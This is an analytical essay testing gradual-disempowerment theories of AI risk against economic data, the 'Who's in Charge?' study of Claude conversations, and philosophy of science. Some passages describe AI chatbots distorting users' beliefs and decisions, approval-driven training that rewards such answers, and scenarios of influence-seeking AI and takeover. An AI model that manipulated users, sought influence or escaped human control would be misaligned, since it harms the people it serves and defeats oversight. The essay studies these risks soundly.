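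The New York Fed found almost none of this second effect between 2019 and 2024. Nearly all of the fall in wages and salaries as a share of output happened within industries, as it had in 1999–2004 and 2007–2012. Firms that replaced workers with AI would produce a fall within industries, but so did whatever caused the two earlier falls. The calculation also uses only fourteen broad sectors, so if a highly profitable company with few employees takes business from a rival in the same sector, the resulting fall counts as within an industry, even if neither company has replaced anyone.

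The New York Fed concluded that the decline in the labour share followed the pattern of earlier recessions and recoveries, and saw little evidence that it would develop differently. Before 2000, the share usually rose in a recession, fell during the recovery and rose again later. After the pandemic it rose, declined modestly and then levelled off. Later figures fit this pattern less well. According to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* (2026), a separate measure from the Bureau of Labor Statistics fell from 53.7 per cent in the first quarter of 2026 to 52.8 per cent in the second, the lowest since that series began in 1947. Two quarters are too few to reject the New York Fed's reading, but so far the expected rise has not begun.

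### What the investment boom adds

The share of national income that employees have lost since the pandemic has mostly gone to companies. Domestic corporate profits before tax averaged 9 per cent of national income in the year before the pandemic and reached a record 13.2 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, a rise of 4.2 points. Employees' share fell by 3.7 points between 2019 and that quarter.

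Technology companies earned about 30 per cent of all profits in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, over the past year, up from less than 20 per cent before the pandemic. The Hindustan Times article attributes much of this to spending on data-centre construction and AI equipment. These companies employ few people for their size. Alphabet, which owns Google, made about six times as much profit as the retailer Walmart last year with fewer than a tenth as many employees.

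The boom in server spending can lower the labour share before AI replaces any workers. A company that sells a server records its profit at once, while the company that buys it spreads the cost over several years. Total profits are therefore high while the spending continues, even if the servers turn out to be of little use.

The spending was already large within months of Kulveit and colleagues' forecast. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software was 4 per cent of the American economy in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92 per cent of its growth (Fortune, 2025). Furman thought growth would have fallen by less than this without the boom, because interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower. He guessed that growth elsewhere might have made up about half the difference. Much of the equipment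 is also imported, and national accounts subtract imports, so the net contribution was smaller than 92 per cent.

Kulveit and colleagues imagined an economy that eventually devotes almost all its activity to AI, including building vast computing infrastructure. The growth figures for early 2025 look like a small step in that direction. However, the boom began before they published, and other technologies have also attracted rushes of investment. The customers of the companies building this infrastructure are also still mostly people or firms run by people.

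The end of the boom would be a better test. If the labour share has fallen mainly because of profits on chips and data centres, it should recover when construction slows. If AI is replacing workers, the labour share should keep falling after construction stops, because AI will still be doing their work. Supporters could commit to that second prediction now.

Loukas Karabarbounis, an economist at the University of Minnesota, told the Wall Street Journal that AI could be lowering the labour share even if it has not yet reduced employment much, because it does some tasks that highly paid workers used to do. A computer science graduate might still find work, but for a lower salary than expected. Such an effect would fit the competition claim, and also the view of AI as a normal technology, provided the change stays slow.

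The fall also doesn't show that people in general have lost income to machines. Profits still go to people, and many American workers have gained from rising share prices through their retirement accounts. The view that owning capital preserves influence predicts something like this, but it applies only to people who have capital, and Bernstein notes that the poorer half of Americans own essentially no shares. In the data so far, income has shifted from workers to shareholders. To detect a shift from people to AI, statisticians would need the separate measure of AI's share that Kulveit and colleagues recommended.

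### Wages, jobs and industries

In Kulveit and colleagues' simplified model, wages first rise and later collapse. Neither has happened on a large scale in the United States. Jared Bernstein quotes figures on his blog, econjared, showing that hourly wages have risen about 3 per cent after inflation since the end of 2019, while profits have risen 50 per cent. In December 2026 economists expected the latest report to show that hourly earnings had risen 3 per cent in a year, slightly less than prices. Bernstein attributes the recent inflation to war, so the small loss of buying power is weak evidence of any effect of AI.

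Hiring has changed more. American employers created 584,000 jobs in 2025, compared with 2 million in 2024, according to *Labor's share of US output falls to record 52.8%* (2026), UA.News' summary of a Fortune report. Drago and Laine expect "pyramid replacement" to begin with a hiring slowdown, with firms taking on fewer juniors before they dismiss anyone.

But employers may have hired less because fewer workers were available. Mark Regets of the National Foundation for American Policy links the slower growth of the labour force to stricter immigration policy, and the foundation estimates that the number of foreign-born workers has fallen by 1.1 to 1.4 million since January 2025. Unemployment was 4.2 per cent in September 2026, and it should be higher if AI had made millions of people unnecessary. But a shortage of workers should push wages up faster than prices, and that has not happened.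 AI and a shortage of workers could both have reduced hiring, and their effects cannot be separated using national totals. Comparing young applicants for jobs that AI can largely do with young applicants for other jobs would come closer to testing Drago and Laine's forecast, since immigration policy affects both groups.

Goldman Sachs analysts estimate that if AI raises productivity by 15 per cent, it could displace 6 to 7 per cent of jobs while firms adopt it, and that new kinds of work will also appear. This estimate could later help to separate the theories. Job losses of that size would fit both ordinary economics and the early stages of disempowerment, but much larger losses, or losses that new work had not offset once firms had finished adopting AI, would favour the gradual theories.

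The New York Fed's work also provides a baseline for checking Critch's forecast about "machine" and "human" industries, which implies that output will move between sectors. The bank's economists built an index that adds up changes in each sector's share of output, whether up or down. The index kept rising after the recessions of 2001 and 2008, but after jumping at the start of the pandemic, it settled at a lower level and stayed there until 2024. It showed no sign of Critch's shift by then. That does not count against him, since he published in 2024 and expects most of the change in the 2030s.

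### Do people hand their judgement to AI?

Kulveit and colleagues also wanted researchers to monitor how AI systems influence their users. *Who's in Charge?* reports an attempt to do this for Claude, Anthropic's AI chatbot. Two of the four researchers, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also worked on the 2025 paper, and the other two worked at Anthropic.

They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person believes false things, makes value judgements that do not reflect his or her own values, or acts against those values. In their example, a woman is deciding whether to support a project that would clear a forest. An AI system might convince her that the forest is only scrubland. It might pressure her into putting economic needs above wildlife when she would normally do the opposite. Or it might draft a public comment that misstates her position, which she sends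 because she is short of time.

By this definition, a person who understands the world and acts on her own values is empowered even if every institution ignores her. Losing a skill or having little power is not necessarily disempowering, so measured disempowerment could stay low even if people lost all their influence over the economy and the state.

The researchers could seldom tell from a transcript what someone truly valued, so they mostly rated each conversation's *potential* to distort beliefs, value judgements or actions. In a severe case, Claude might confirm a user's delusion about a government plot, or the user might let Claude make decisions in many areas of life. The researchers looked separately for signs that the harm had occurred, such as a user who regretted sending a message Claude had written.

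The sample was 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a more capable one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of those given by people. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, since moderate and severe are only one level apart.

Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. There were also signs of actual harm. In about one conversation in 2,100, a user appeared to have adopted a distorted belief, and in about one in 5,600, a user appeared to have acted against their own values. These figures for actual harm are probably underestimates, because people who regret following advice may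 never return to say so.

The rates varied widely by subject. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1 per cent of those about software, which made up about 40 per cent of use. In some conversations about romantic relationships, users asked the chatbot for the exact wording of every message, sent it, and came back for the next one. Even a low rate can amount to many conversations. A chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs if the same rate applied.

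To measure the trend, the researchers used a different sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe disempowerment potential became more common over the year and rose sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent. Signs of actual harm increased during the summer and then declined. The rates also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards more personal subjects does not fully explain the growth.

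It is still hard to tell whether Claude's users as a whole changed. People who rate conversations are not typical users, and the mix of raters may have shifted. As the models improved, fewer people may have had a reason to complain about simple errors, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the sample. Users may also have grown more willing to discuss their problems. New Claude models appeared at about the time of the increase, but the rates rose over several months instead of jumping on the release date.

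The ratings bear more directly on the theory, which holds that AI may pursue harmful rewards more effectively than people do. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher proportion of thumbs up than average, as did those in which users had adopted false beliefs. Only those in which users showed signs of regret or acting against their values scored well below average. A company that trained its AI only to win approval would therefore have a reason to make it more disempowering.

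The researchers tested whether one such incentive had entered Anthropic's training. Developers often train a "preference model" to predict which answers people will like, then use its scores to shape the AI's behaviour. The team had a Claude model write 3,600 prompts, kept the 360 most likely to draw out disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and let an Anthropic preference model choose among them. Choosing the highest-scoring answers barely changed the rate of disempowering ones, so on these artificial prompts, at least, the company had not simply passed a harmful incentive on to its product. The preference model had been trained to favour honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which may have offset some of the pull of users' approval.

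None of this evidence helps decide between gradual disempowerment and its rivals. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect people to stay in control, can accept that a small share of users rely too heavily on chatbots. To judge how much AI adds to the problem, researchers would also need to know how often friends, fortune-tellers and internet forums lead people to false beliefs or bad decisions. The most useful result is the baseline, because the team published its prompts and rating scales and others can apply them to different chatbots. Supporters of the theory could now predict how much the rates will rise and among which users.

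### Do governments still respond to voters?

The forecast about states applies only to governments that no longer need their citizens' work, taxes and loyalty, and no large democracy has reached that point. American employees still earn about half of national income, so the government still has a great deal of pay to tax. Karabarbounis also points out that taxes on capital have fallen worldwide over the long period in which labour's share of income declined. Governments that planned to fund themselves from AI companies' profits would need to tax those profits heavily, so lower capital taxes are a move away from the situation the theory describes. Revenue from companies could still grow if profits keep rising, but that has not yet made workers dispensable.

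Voters have continued to punish governments that displease them. The Hindustan Times article links slow wage growth and rising costs to the anger that helped the Democrats make large gains in the 2026 midterm elections. This is evidence that economic discontent still affects who holds office, but it is at most weak evidence against gradual disempowerment, because the theory allows elections to continue and its supporters could describe the result as resistance that will fade. A change of party also does not show that policy will change as voters wanted.

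Jason Draho of UBS, a Swiss bank, thinks that if workers' share of income continues to fall sharply, "politics start to push back", which limits how far the share can fall. He also expects competition to reduce the profits of companies such as the chipmaker Nvidia. Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps. If governments elected on promises to raise workers' share of income stop its fall without their economies falling behind, Draho will have been right. If several such governments try and the share keeps falling, or if they give up because of foreign competition, the result will favour Kulveit and colleagues.

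## Have the theories been protected by ad hoc adjustments?

No forecast of gradual disempowerment has clearly failed yet, so supporters have not needed an ad hoc adjustment. But Kulveit and colleagues' paper includes three ideas that supporters could later use to explain away a failure: prosperity may mask a loss of influence, a remedy in one system may shift the burden to another, and the harm may be hard to recognise in advance. Any of these could be true, and they become excuses only if supporters state them so loosely that no observation could conflict with them.

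Supporters have also extended the theory since January 2025, mostly in reply to critics. We can ask whether each addition made the theory easier or harder to test.

### Prosperity that masks lost influence

A rich man whose relatives handle all his money may live comfortably for years before he notices that he no longer decides anything. Kulveit and colleagues think whole societies could end up in a similar position.

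One version of this idea rules out nothing, because it fits any course the economy might take. Falling living standards are taken as absolute disempowerment, and rising living standards are taken as prosperity that hides relative disempowerment.

The claim that prosperity masks a loss of influence can be tested if the two are measured separately. Researchers could measure influence by how often governments adopt policies that most citizens favour. Supporters could then predict that this rate will fall in countries where households live increasingly on AI profits, even as incomes rise. If the rate held steady for decades after most paid work had disappeared, the prediction would have failed. Masking also implies that people will go on believing they have influence after the measure has dropped. If prosperous people noticed their loss of influence at once and complained, prosperity would not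 be masking it.

Matthew Barnett pointed out in a comment on the paper's Effective Altruism Forum page, on the day it appeared, that groups often lose relative power as economies grow, as the aristocracy did during the Industrial Revolution, and that people do not generally regard this as bad. He disputes only that a peaceful decline in influence must be harmful. A study could therefore confirm the forecast of declining influence without changing his mind, which is a good reason to measure influence separately from judging whether losing it is a catastrophe.

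### Remedies that shift the burden

Kulveit has used the idea of burden-shifting to answer a critique. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, posted online, objects that people will still own capital when their labour is worth nothing. It argues that AI systems could invest this capital for them, and that governments could tax any income that went to AI at more than 50 per cent. Kulveit replied that property rights and taxes both rely on the state to enforce them, so the state becomes "a more load-bearing component of the system". He added that money can be collected in someone's name without that person having much control over it. Britain's tax authority, for example, still bears the monarch's title, though monarchs lost control of the revenue long ago.

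The critic asked why the state would matter more than it does now, since property already depends on it completely. Another defender of the paper answered that people who can still earn wages can survive losing their savings, while a pensioner who loses a pension may starve. This is a good answer because it identifies what would change, which is that people would have nothing to fall back on if the state failed them, even though the state would be no more necessary than before.

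Supporters who use the idea carelessly can explain away any success. If redistribution works, they can say that politics is now under strain. If politics holds up, they can point to culture, and if culture looks healthy, they can return to the economy. Unless they set a time limit, they can always name another system that might fail next.

To rule something out, supporters would have to name the system that will fail, the sign of failure and a date. One policy proposed in the critique would make a suitable test. A government would tax AI, give everyone some of the money, require them to invest it and let them spend only the returns, so nobody would need a new payment from the state each year. The burden-shifting argument implies that governments would eventually seize or restrict these accounts, and sooner where they needed citizens' work least. If highly automated countries left the accounts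 alone for several decades, the argument's prediction would have failed in a case where it should have held.

### Harm that is hard to recognise

Kulveit and colleagues warn that people may not recognise gradual disempowerment until it is too late to reverse. A supporter who reads this warning loosely can treat a lack of evidence as support, by saying that the theory predicts we would see no signs.

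Probability theory does not allow this. Let *T* be the theory and *E* the discovery of warning signs. Then

*P*(*T*) = *P*(*E*) × *P*(*T* | *E*) + *P*(not *E*) × *P*(*T* | not *E*)

The theory's current probability is an average of its probability if researchers find signs of disempowerment and its probability if they do not, weighted by how likely each outcome is. Suppose the current probability is 0.2 and researchers are as likely to find signs as not. If finding them would raise the probability to 0.3, finding none must lower it to 0.1. Supporters who would count a steep fall in the labour share as evidence for the theory must therefore count a stable labour share as at least slight evidence against it.

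The better version specifies who will miss the harm and for how long. Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators of human influence, so they must think that careful measurement can detect what ordinary observers overlook. They could predict that an index of influence will fall for at least five years before most people say in surveys that they have lost control. This prediction would fail if the public noticed first, or if AI took over most work and neither the index nor public opinion changed. It also bears on when to act. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that a slow process gives people time to understand it and respond, so most of the work can wait. This advice is sensible only if the signs appear while people can still act on them.

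In the discussion beneath that critique, a defender of the paper conceded that it is unclear what could make its supporters happy about the long-term future, even in principle. The defender also compared the theory to a game against a chess master, in which a beginner can predict the result but not the winning moves. One reader later reported hearing the theory described as "indefinite pessimism", and explained that it is less definite than other theories about what form the harm will take but gives a more robust reason to expect some.

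The comparison with a chess master makes the theory look more testable and better supported than it is. A forecast that the master will win can be checked within a few hours, and it rests on thousands of earlier games between strong and weak players. The forecast that people will lose control has no date and no comparable record behind it. If supporters can't say what evidence would reassure them, they can't say what would count against the theory either.

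Supporters also disagree about whether the process has started. One co-author wrote in the same discussion that its dynamics are "already at play", citing the race to develop AI as an example. Duvenaud puts more emphasis on the break that comes once people are redundant. Either view is defensible, but a supporter who cites today's trends when they look bad and dismisses them as premature when they look good is switching between the two.

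### Jedlička's missing forces

The philosopher Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, published the most systematic critique, *Why do we need social singularity?*, in August 2026. He argues that the scenarios of Kulveit and colleagues and of Kasirzadeh contain feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows a process down, as a thermostat does. He also thinks the scenarios treat technology as the cause of events and people as onlookers.

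A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose that people have lost the same small amount of influence, *x*, over the economy and over the state. Each year the loss in one system adds *bx* to the loss in the other, while strikes, new laws and other corrections remove *ax* from each. Then

d*x*/d*t* = (*b* − *a*)*x*

If *b* is 5 per cent a year and *a* is 10 per cent, the loss halves about every 14 years. If *a* drops to 2 per cent, the loss doubles about every 23 years. If a scenario leaves out *a*, every loss grows, however small it starts. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises the related question of why systems that now serve people fairly well would not help keep one another that way. In the model, *b* magnifies gains in influence just as it magnifies losses, so the links between systems do not by themselves explain why things would get worse.

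The main correcting force Jedlička proposes is organised resistance. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may organise better than the Luddites did. Jedlička imagines politics dividing between "AI-loyalists", whose living depends on the industry, and movements of people who have lost work or independence because of AI.

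Jedlička also objects to the forecast that disempowerment will be global. The European Union has strict AI laws and a tradition of protecting workers, the Chinese Communist Party keeps tight control over the economy and public debate, and the United States has mostly relied on voluntary measures. He expects AI to spread at different speeds and with different results in these places.

The charge of omission is slightly too strong, because Kulveit and colleagues do discuss revolt and argue that automated security forces could suppress it. They also discuss countries that limit AI, and expect them to fall behind. In the model, they think *a* will shrink as institutions stop needing people. Jedlička notes the passage on revolt but finds it thin. His own examples do little to settle the matter. He concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. The screenwriters won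 limits on AI, but they could stop production because the studios needed their scripts, as the dependence claim predicts.

A progressive response would use the theory to predict where resistance will succeed. If the dependence claim is right, strikes over AI should win concessions in occupations where employers still need people and fail in occupations where AI can do the job, even when the same union organises both. Countries that restrict AI should lose investment and relax their rules, starting with those under the most competitive pressure. A heavily automated country that kept strong protections and stayed competitive for twenty years would count against the theory. Supporters could also predict whether collective-action problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together, which Duvenaud regards as an open empirical question. They could test their prediction by looking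 at whether negotiators with good AI advisers reach more agreements.

A defender of the theory could respond ad hoc by claiming that any successful movement had only delayed the outcome, that AI companies had secretly let it win, or that each country that held out was a special case. No new predictions would follow from these claims.

Jedlička's own account has the same weakness. He says it is not a complete predictive model, and he allows for disempowerment, backlash, open conflict and AI takeover. He can even imagine events following the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupts them. He identifies forces that supporters of gradual disempowerment theories need to estimate, but he does not offer a rival theory that predicts anything theirs do not.

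### Cowen's objections and the replies

Tyler Cowen called the original paper one of the smarter arguments he had seen, but said he was very far from convinced. In *Gradual Empowerment?*, on his blog Marginal Revolution, he raised three objections in addition to his point about the weak bargaining power of individuals.

Cowen asked when humans were ever in control. Mowshowitz replied that no single body was in charge, but that human preferences, unequally weighted, still shaped most of what happened. Because power required people's cooperation, he argued, they could replace a system that failed badly enough. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a point similar to Cowen's but is more sympathetic to the theory. The theory assumes that institutions now serve people well enough to correct their own mistakes, and if that assumption is wrong,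 the conclusions that depend on it need to be reconsidered. Cowen's question shows why supporters need a baseline for human influence. Without one, they could blame AI for failures that are centuries old, and critics could deny any loss by saying that people never had influence.

Cowen also doubted that AI would escape human ownership. People were already copying the Chinese model DeepSeek cheaply, so he expected a decentralised future with many owners and many checks. Mowshowitz answered that he had this same future in mind, because he expects competition to push owners to leave even obedient AI unsupervised.

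Cowen's last objection was that the paper gives no real argument that AI systems would collude against people, and that systems in China and America seem unlikely to. This objection does not apply, because the theory does not need AI systems to collude. Mowshowitz points out that the word "collusion" does not appear in the paper, and he thinks it is humans who would have to collude, in order to stop the competition.

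*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes a stronger version of the ownership objection. It accepts that most people could lose influence, but asks how the few who run the leading states and AI companies would lose theirs. They could ask truthful AI advisers what was coming, and there are few enough of them to make a deal. It concludes that a small elite is more likely to end up with extreme power. Kulveit replied that the person nominally in charge of a large institution often serves it more than they control it, and again cited the British monarchy. Another reader objected that kings did not lose power quietly. Charles I and Louis XVI were beheaded, and later British kings gave way with those examples in mind. On that reading, the history of monarchy looks more like a series of violent takeovers than a gradual loss of control.

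These exchanges have added at least four claims to the theory or made them more explicit:

| Addition | What prompted it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Owners who supervise their AI lose to those who do not (Mowshowitz) | Cowen's point that people will own AI | Closely supervised firms do just as well |
| Income from capital is less safe than wages, because people have no fallback | The objection that people will live on investments | Automated states leave citizens' capital alone for decades |
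| An institution's AI serves the institution and not the person at its head (Kulveit) | The objection that leaders will keep their power | Leaders easily turn the AI to purposes that harm the institution |
| Delegating to AI erodes people's abilities, which makes resistance harder (*Policy myopia*) | An extension of the theory in 2026 | People who delegate most resist as effectively as others |

Each of these additions has empirical content, because it could turn out to be false. They also fit the programme's method of asking what institutions need from people and what happens when that need disappears. Lakatos would class them as unconfirmed until someone tests them.

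### The shell-games counter-charge

In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), a personal essay not written on behalf of his co-authors, Kulveit complains that it is the critics who keep changing their argument. When he says that automation will weaken people's economic power, critics answer that the state will redistribute income. When he says that the state will have less reason to do so, they answer that democratic institutions and cultural values will prevent the worst. When he says that culture may drift as well, they look to the economy or the government for a solution. Each answer is reasonable on its own, but a falling need for people weakens all three systems at once. He also finds that specialists in one system tend to place their hopes in another.

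He took the phrase from *Shell games*, a post by TsviBT. The post describes an inventor who claims to have built a perpetual-motion machine, a wheel kept turning for ever by its own sliding weights. Whenever a questioner finds a stage at which the weights need a push, the inventor says the push comes from somewhere else in the machine.

Physicists can dismiss a perpetual motion machine without tracing every part, because conservation of energy means it cannot produce more energy than it takes in. No similar law rules out the state making up for what people lose in the economy. In Kulveit's argument, the dependence claim plays the role of that law, but his critics dispute it. His complaint is fair against anyone who names a different safeguard each time, but it doesn't apply to a critic who picks one, such as elections, and defends it.

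One reader of the LessWrong version of the essay raised a hard case. Modern economies support many people who do not work, and the reader asked why institutions had not already abandoned them. Another reader replied that workers care about relatives who cannot work. If so, people without working relatives should fare worse than others equally unable to work. Researchers could check this in existing pension and disability benefit records.

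Kulveit also describes a "flinch", in which intelligent people seem to follow the argument and then turn to a more familiar topic. He suggests that careers, funding and the interests of AI companies make the subject uncomfortable, and says this illustrates how systems shape human thought in ways that reinforce their own course. This explanation is risky, because if rejecting the theory is taken to illustrate it, nobody's opinion can count against it. Popper complained that Marxists put disbelief down to class interest and psychoanalysts put it down to repression, so that even their critics seemed to confirm their theories. Kulveit is tentative about the idea and ends by saying he does not know what is really going on. A commenter offered a simpler explanation, that most people hear a short summary, find it unlikely and stop reading.

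Other commenters suggested two ways to stop both sides from shifting the problem from one system to another. One wanted supporters to work through detailed examples, such as how a particular state might look in five years and how cheap machine thinking would affect its democracy. Another proposed a diagram of the main influences between systems, so that critics could point out any that were missing. Either would require supporters to say where they expect failure and critics to say what would prevent it.

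### Was the gradual story a rescue for sudden takeover?

The dates do not support the idea that the whole theory is an ad hoc adjustment. A sceptic might suspect that when no sudden AI takeover came, the people who had warned of one switched to predicting a catastrophe too slow to refute.

Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) already covered both sudden disasters, such as a badly programmed superintelligence, and "whimpers", in which civilisation slowly and irrevocably develops away from what people value. Kulveit and colleagues quote the philosopher's passage on whimpers as a forerunner of their own idea. The first version of Bostrom's paper dates from 2001, when no forecast of AI takeover had come due, so the gradual scenario was not introduced to save a failed forecast.

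Paul Christiano published *What failure looks like* in March 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT. He said that failure would probably not look like the usual picture of a malicious AI quickly overpowering humanity. In the first half of his account, machine learning optimizes what people can measure at the expense of what they want. The second half ends in sudden breakdowns caused by AI systems that have learned to seek influence. He returned to the slower scenario on the podcast AXRP (2021), where he imagined people delegating work to 100 billion AI "employees". By then, people would have no other options, and the system could stop anyone who tried to reverse the change.

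Christiano had a strategic reason for describing a slow failure. He wanted to let readers separate objections to any risk at all from objections to aggravating factors such as very rapid progress. This made the general warning depend less on a disputed assumption, but he was responding to disagreement, not to a failed prediction. Critch and Russell had a different motive in 2023, which was to classify every large-scale risk from AI by who would be responsible for it. Their story of automated companies illustrated harm for which no one in particular is to blame.

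Supporters have also kept the older forecast of a rapid takeover. Kulveit calls the risk of a rapid loss of control "real and unacceptably high". He says the gradual theory matters most if that does not happen first, and that gradual disempowerment would make coups more likely. Critch, Duvenaud and Mowshowitz all think either could happen. The gradual theory neither replaces the takeover forecast nor explains why it failed, as an ad hoc rescue would.

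The suspicion has more force against the broader claim that AI will probably cause an existential catastrophe. Every additional route to disaster makes that claim harder to refute, because a critic who disproves one route still has to disprove the others. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that there is no standard argument for critics to answer. Listing several dangers is legitimate, since there may be several, but people who do so have to lower their overall estimate when one of them fails to appear. By Critch's figures, an 85 per cent chance of extinction should drop to 77 per cent if people keep control of the first AGI systems, and a forecaster who still said 85 would be using the gradual theory to rescue the one that failed.

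## Is the test fair to a young theory about society?

Lakatos worked out his test mainly on physics and astronomy. Physicists had two centuries to develop Newton's programme and broadly agreed on its core, and astronomers' forecasts had no effect on the planets. Gradual disempowerment theories received their fullest statement less than two years ago, their supporters have never agreed on a core, and the people whose behaviour they forecast can read the forecasts and may change their behaviour in response. Scholars have already applied the test to two theories about society, Marxism and the realist theory of international relations, and their disputes show where it has problems.

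### A test without a deadline

Lakatos accepted that a degenerating programme can recover, so his test includes no deadline for giving one up. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend pressed this point in an essay for Lakatos and Musgrave's 1970 volume. He asked why scientists who may wait for a programme to recover should not wait a little longer. A fixed time limit might end a programme shortly before it succeeded, but without a limit the test never requires anyone to abandon a programme.

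Lakatos replied that Feyerabend had confused appraisal with advice. The test measures how a programme has done so far. A scientist who knows the result may still rationally work on a degenerating programme, even after a rival has overtaken it, just as a gambler may rationally bet at long odds. But the scientist may not deny that the programme's record is poor. In *Beyond Lakatos*, Abe (2010) likewise thinks that readers often mistake Lakatos's historical tally for a way to choose between theories.

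This reply works for individual scientists. But Lakatos also said that journals should refuse papers from degenerating programmes and that foundations should refuse them money. Editors and foundations have to decide by some date, so for them the appraisal does turn into advice. They can set their own deadline and still accept that a theory that misses it may turn out to be right. For example, a foundation could pay for research on gradual disempowerment for five years, ask for dated forecasts at the start, and spend its money elsewhere if none succeeded.

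### Marxism and its branches

Lakatos had personal experience of Marxism, the theory he condemned most harshly. He had been a communist official in Hungary, spent three years in prison under the communist government, and fled after the Soviet invasion of 1956. Besides the failed predictions about poverty and the first revolution, he listed the predictions that socialist societies would have no revolutions and that socialist countries would have no conflicts of interest with each other. Hungarians rose up in 1956, and the Soviet Union and China later fell out. He said Marxists had explained away both events afterwards too.

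In *Marxismo como Ciência*, a translation of his 1990 essay, the sociologist Michael Burawoy (2025) accepted Lakatos's standard but disputed his verdict on Marxism. Lakatos had treated Marxism as one programme with one core. Burawoy found seven main claims in Marx's 1859 preface, including that economic conditions limit the forms law and politics can take, and that class struggle drives the change from one economic system to the next. Because Marxists have never agreed on how to read these claims, Burawoy described Marxism as a family of overlapping cores with several branches, some progressive and others degenerating.

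Three branches of Marxism grew out of the same anomaly. By the 1890s capitalism had not collapsed, and workers in the richest countries showed little desire for revolution. Eduard Bernstein gave up parts of the core and argued that capitalism could evolve peacefully into socialism. Karl Kautsky kept the core and said that a revolution would be premature because capitalism still had room to grow, but he did not say when it would stop being premature. Rosa Luxemburg also kept the core, but she drew new predictions from it. She argued that capitalists would seek markets abroad, and that the great powers would fight over the world once they had divided it among themselves. Burawoy counts her branch as progressive. She published the full theory in 1913, a year before the First World War, though by then people with no interest in Marx also feared a European war.

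Leon Trotsky made a riskier forecast. In 1906 he argued that capitalism had reached Russia late, with money from the state and foreign investors, and had produced weak capitalists and a militant working class packed into huge factories. He thought only the workers could lead a revolution against the tsar, and that they would not stop until they had reached socialism. Orthodox Russian Marxists expected a long capitalist period first. The Bolsheviks took power in 1917, eleven years after Trotsky's forecast, so Lakatos was wrong to say that Marxists explained the Russian Revolution only afterwards. Trotsky also warned that the revolution would turn against itself unless workers in the West revolted too. He mistakenly expected them to take power there. They did not, and the Soviet Union became a dictatorship.

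Burawoy chose his progressive branches when he already knew how events had turned out. Marxism has had so many writers that anyone who reads them all in hindsight will find some who were right. Trotsky's forecast also contradicted the orthodox one, so if both counted in Marxism's favour, a first revolution in either an advanced or a backward country would have confirmed it. A fair assessor would credit Trotsky's version and mark the orthodox version down.

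Supporters of gradual disempowerment are more likely to repeat Kautsky's answer than any other. If people still have their influence in 2040, a supporter could say that AI is not yet capable enough. That reply would be legitimate if the supporter had stated beforehand how much work AI must be able to do before people's influence falls, but otherwise it would only postpone the forecast.

### The dispute over the balance of power

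Realists hold that states compete for power and security because there is no world government to protect them. In 1979 the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz drew a definite prediction from this. Wherever states want to survive and have no ruler above them, they will balance power, by arming themselves or by forming alliances against the strongest. Other realists then compared the prediction with history and reached different conclusions:

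| Realist | How states respond to a strong or dangerous rival |
|---|---|
| Kenneth Waltz (1979) | They balance against the most powerful state |
| Stephen Walt (1987) | They balance against the most threatening state, which may not be the most powerful |
| Thomas Christensen and Jack Snyder (1990) | Where there are several great powers, they may leave the balancing to others or follow reckless allies into war |
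| Randall Schweller (1994) | They more often join the stronger side, hoping to share its gains |

Vasquez (1997), in *The Realist Paradigm and Degenerative versus Progressive Research Programs*, judged this series to be degenerating. Walt studied alliances in the Middle East between 1955 and 1979 and found that states did not balance power in the way Waltz expected, but he presented his "balance of threat" as a refinement of the older theory. Vasquez thought the new phrase hid a failed prediction and added nothing beyond the evidence that contradicted the theory.

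His broader complaint was that whatever states do, one version or another is confirmed, so realists in effect offer the bet "Heads, I win; tails, you lose." Suppose that states have five equally likely ways of responding to a rival. A theory that allows one of them has a 20 per cent chance of fitting any given case by luck, and a family of theories that together allow four has an 80 per cent chance.

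The historian Paul Schroeder had already reported that European states between 1648 and 1945 mostly did not balance. Many hid from Napoleon or joined him, and those that resisted did so because France kept attacking them. Colin Elman and Miriam Fendius Elman answered that hiding, joining the stronger side and fighting preventive wars are all compatible with realist assumptions. Vasquez saw this defence as further evidence of degeneration, because it meant that almost nothing a state did could count against realism.

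The *American Political Science Review* printed replies alongside Vasquez's article. Waltz (1997), in *Evaluating Theories*, accused Vasquez of distorting Lakatos and of grouping together realists with quite different assumptions. He also argued that the final test of a theory is how well it explains, not how well it predicts. Walt (1997), in *The Progressive Power of Realism*, objected that most historians and philosophers of science had rejected Lakatos's model, that disagreement among realists was a healthy sign, and that Vasquez had overlooked the most progressive work. He added that Vasquez's reading of Lakatos would justify abandoning most, if not all, social science. Schweller described the new research on alliances as refining Waltz's proposition, not refuting it.

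Much of this dispute is about how to group the theories, and Vasquez and Walt could have disagreed about that even if they had agreed on every fact about alliances. If Waltz and Schweller belong to rival programmes, it is normal for their theories to contradict each other, and evidence for Schweller's counts against Waltz's. If they belong to the same programme, hardly any evidence can count against it.

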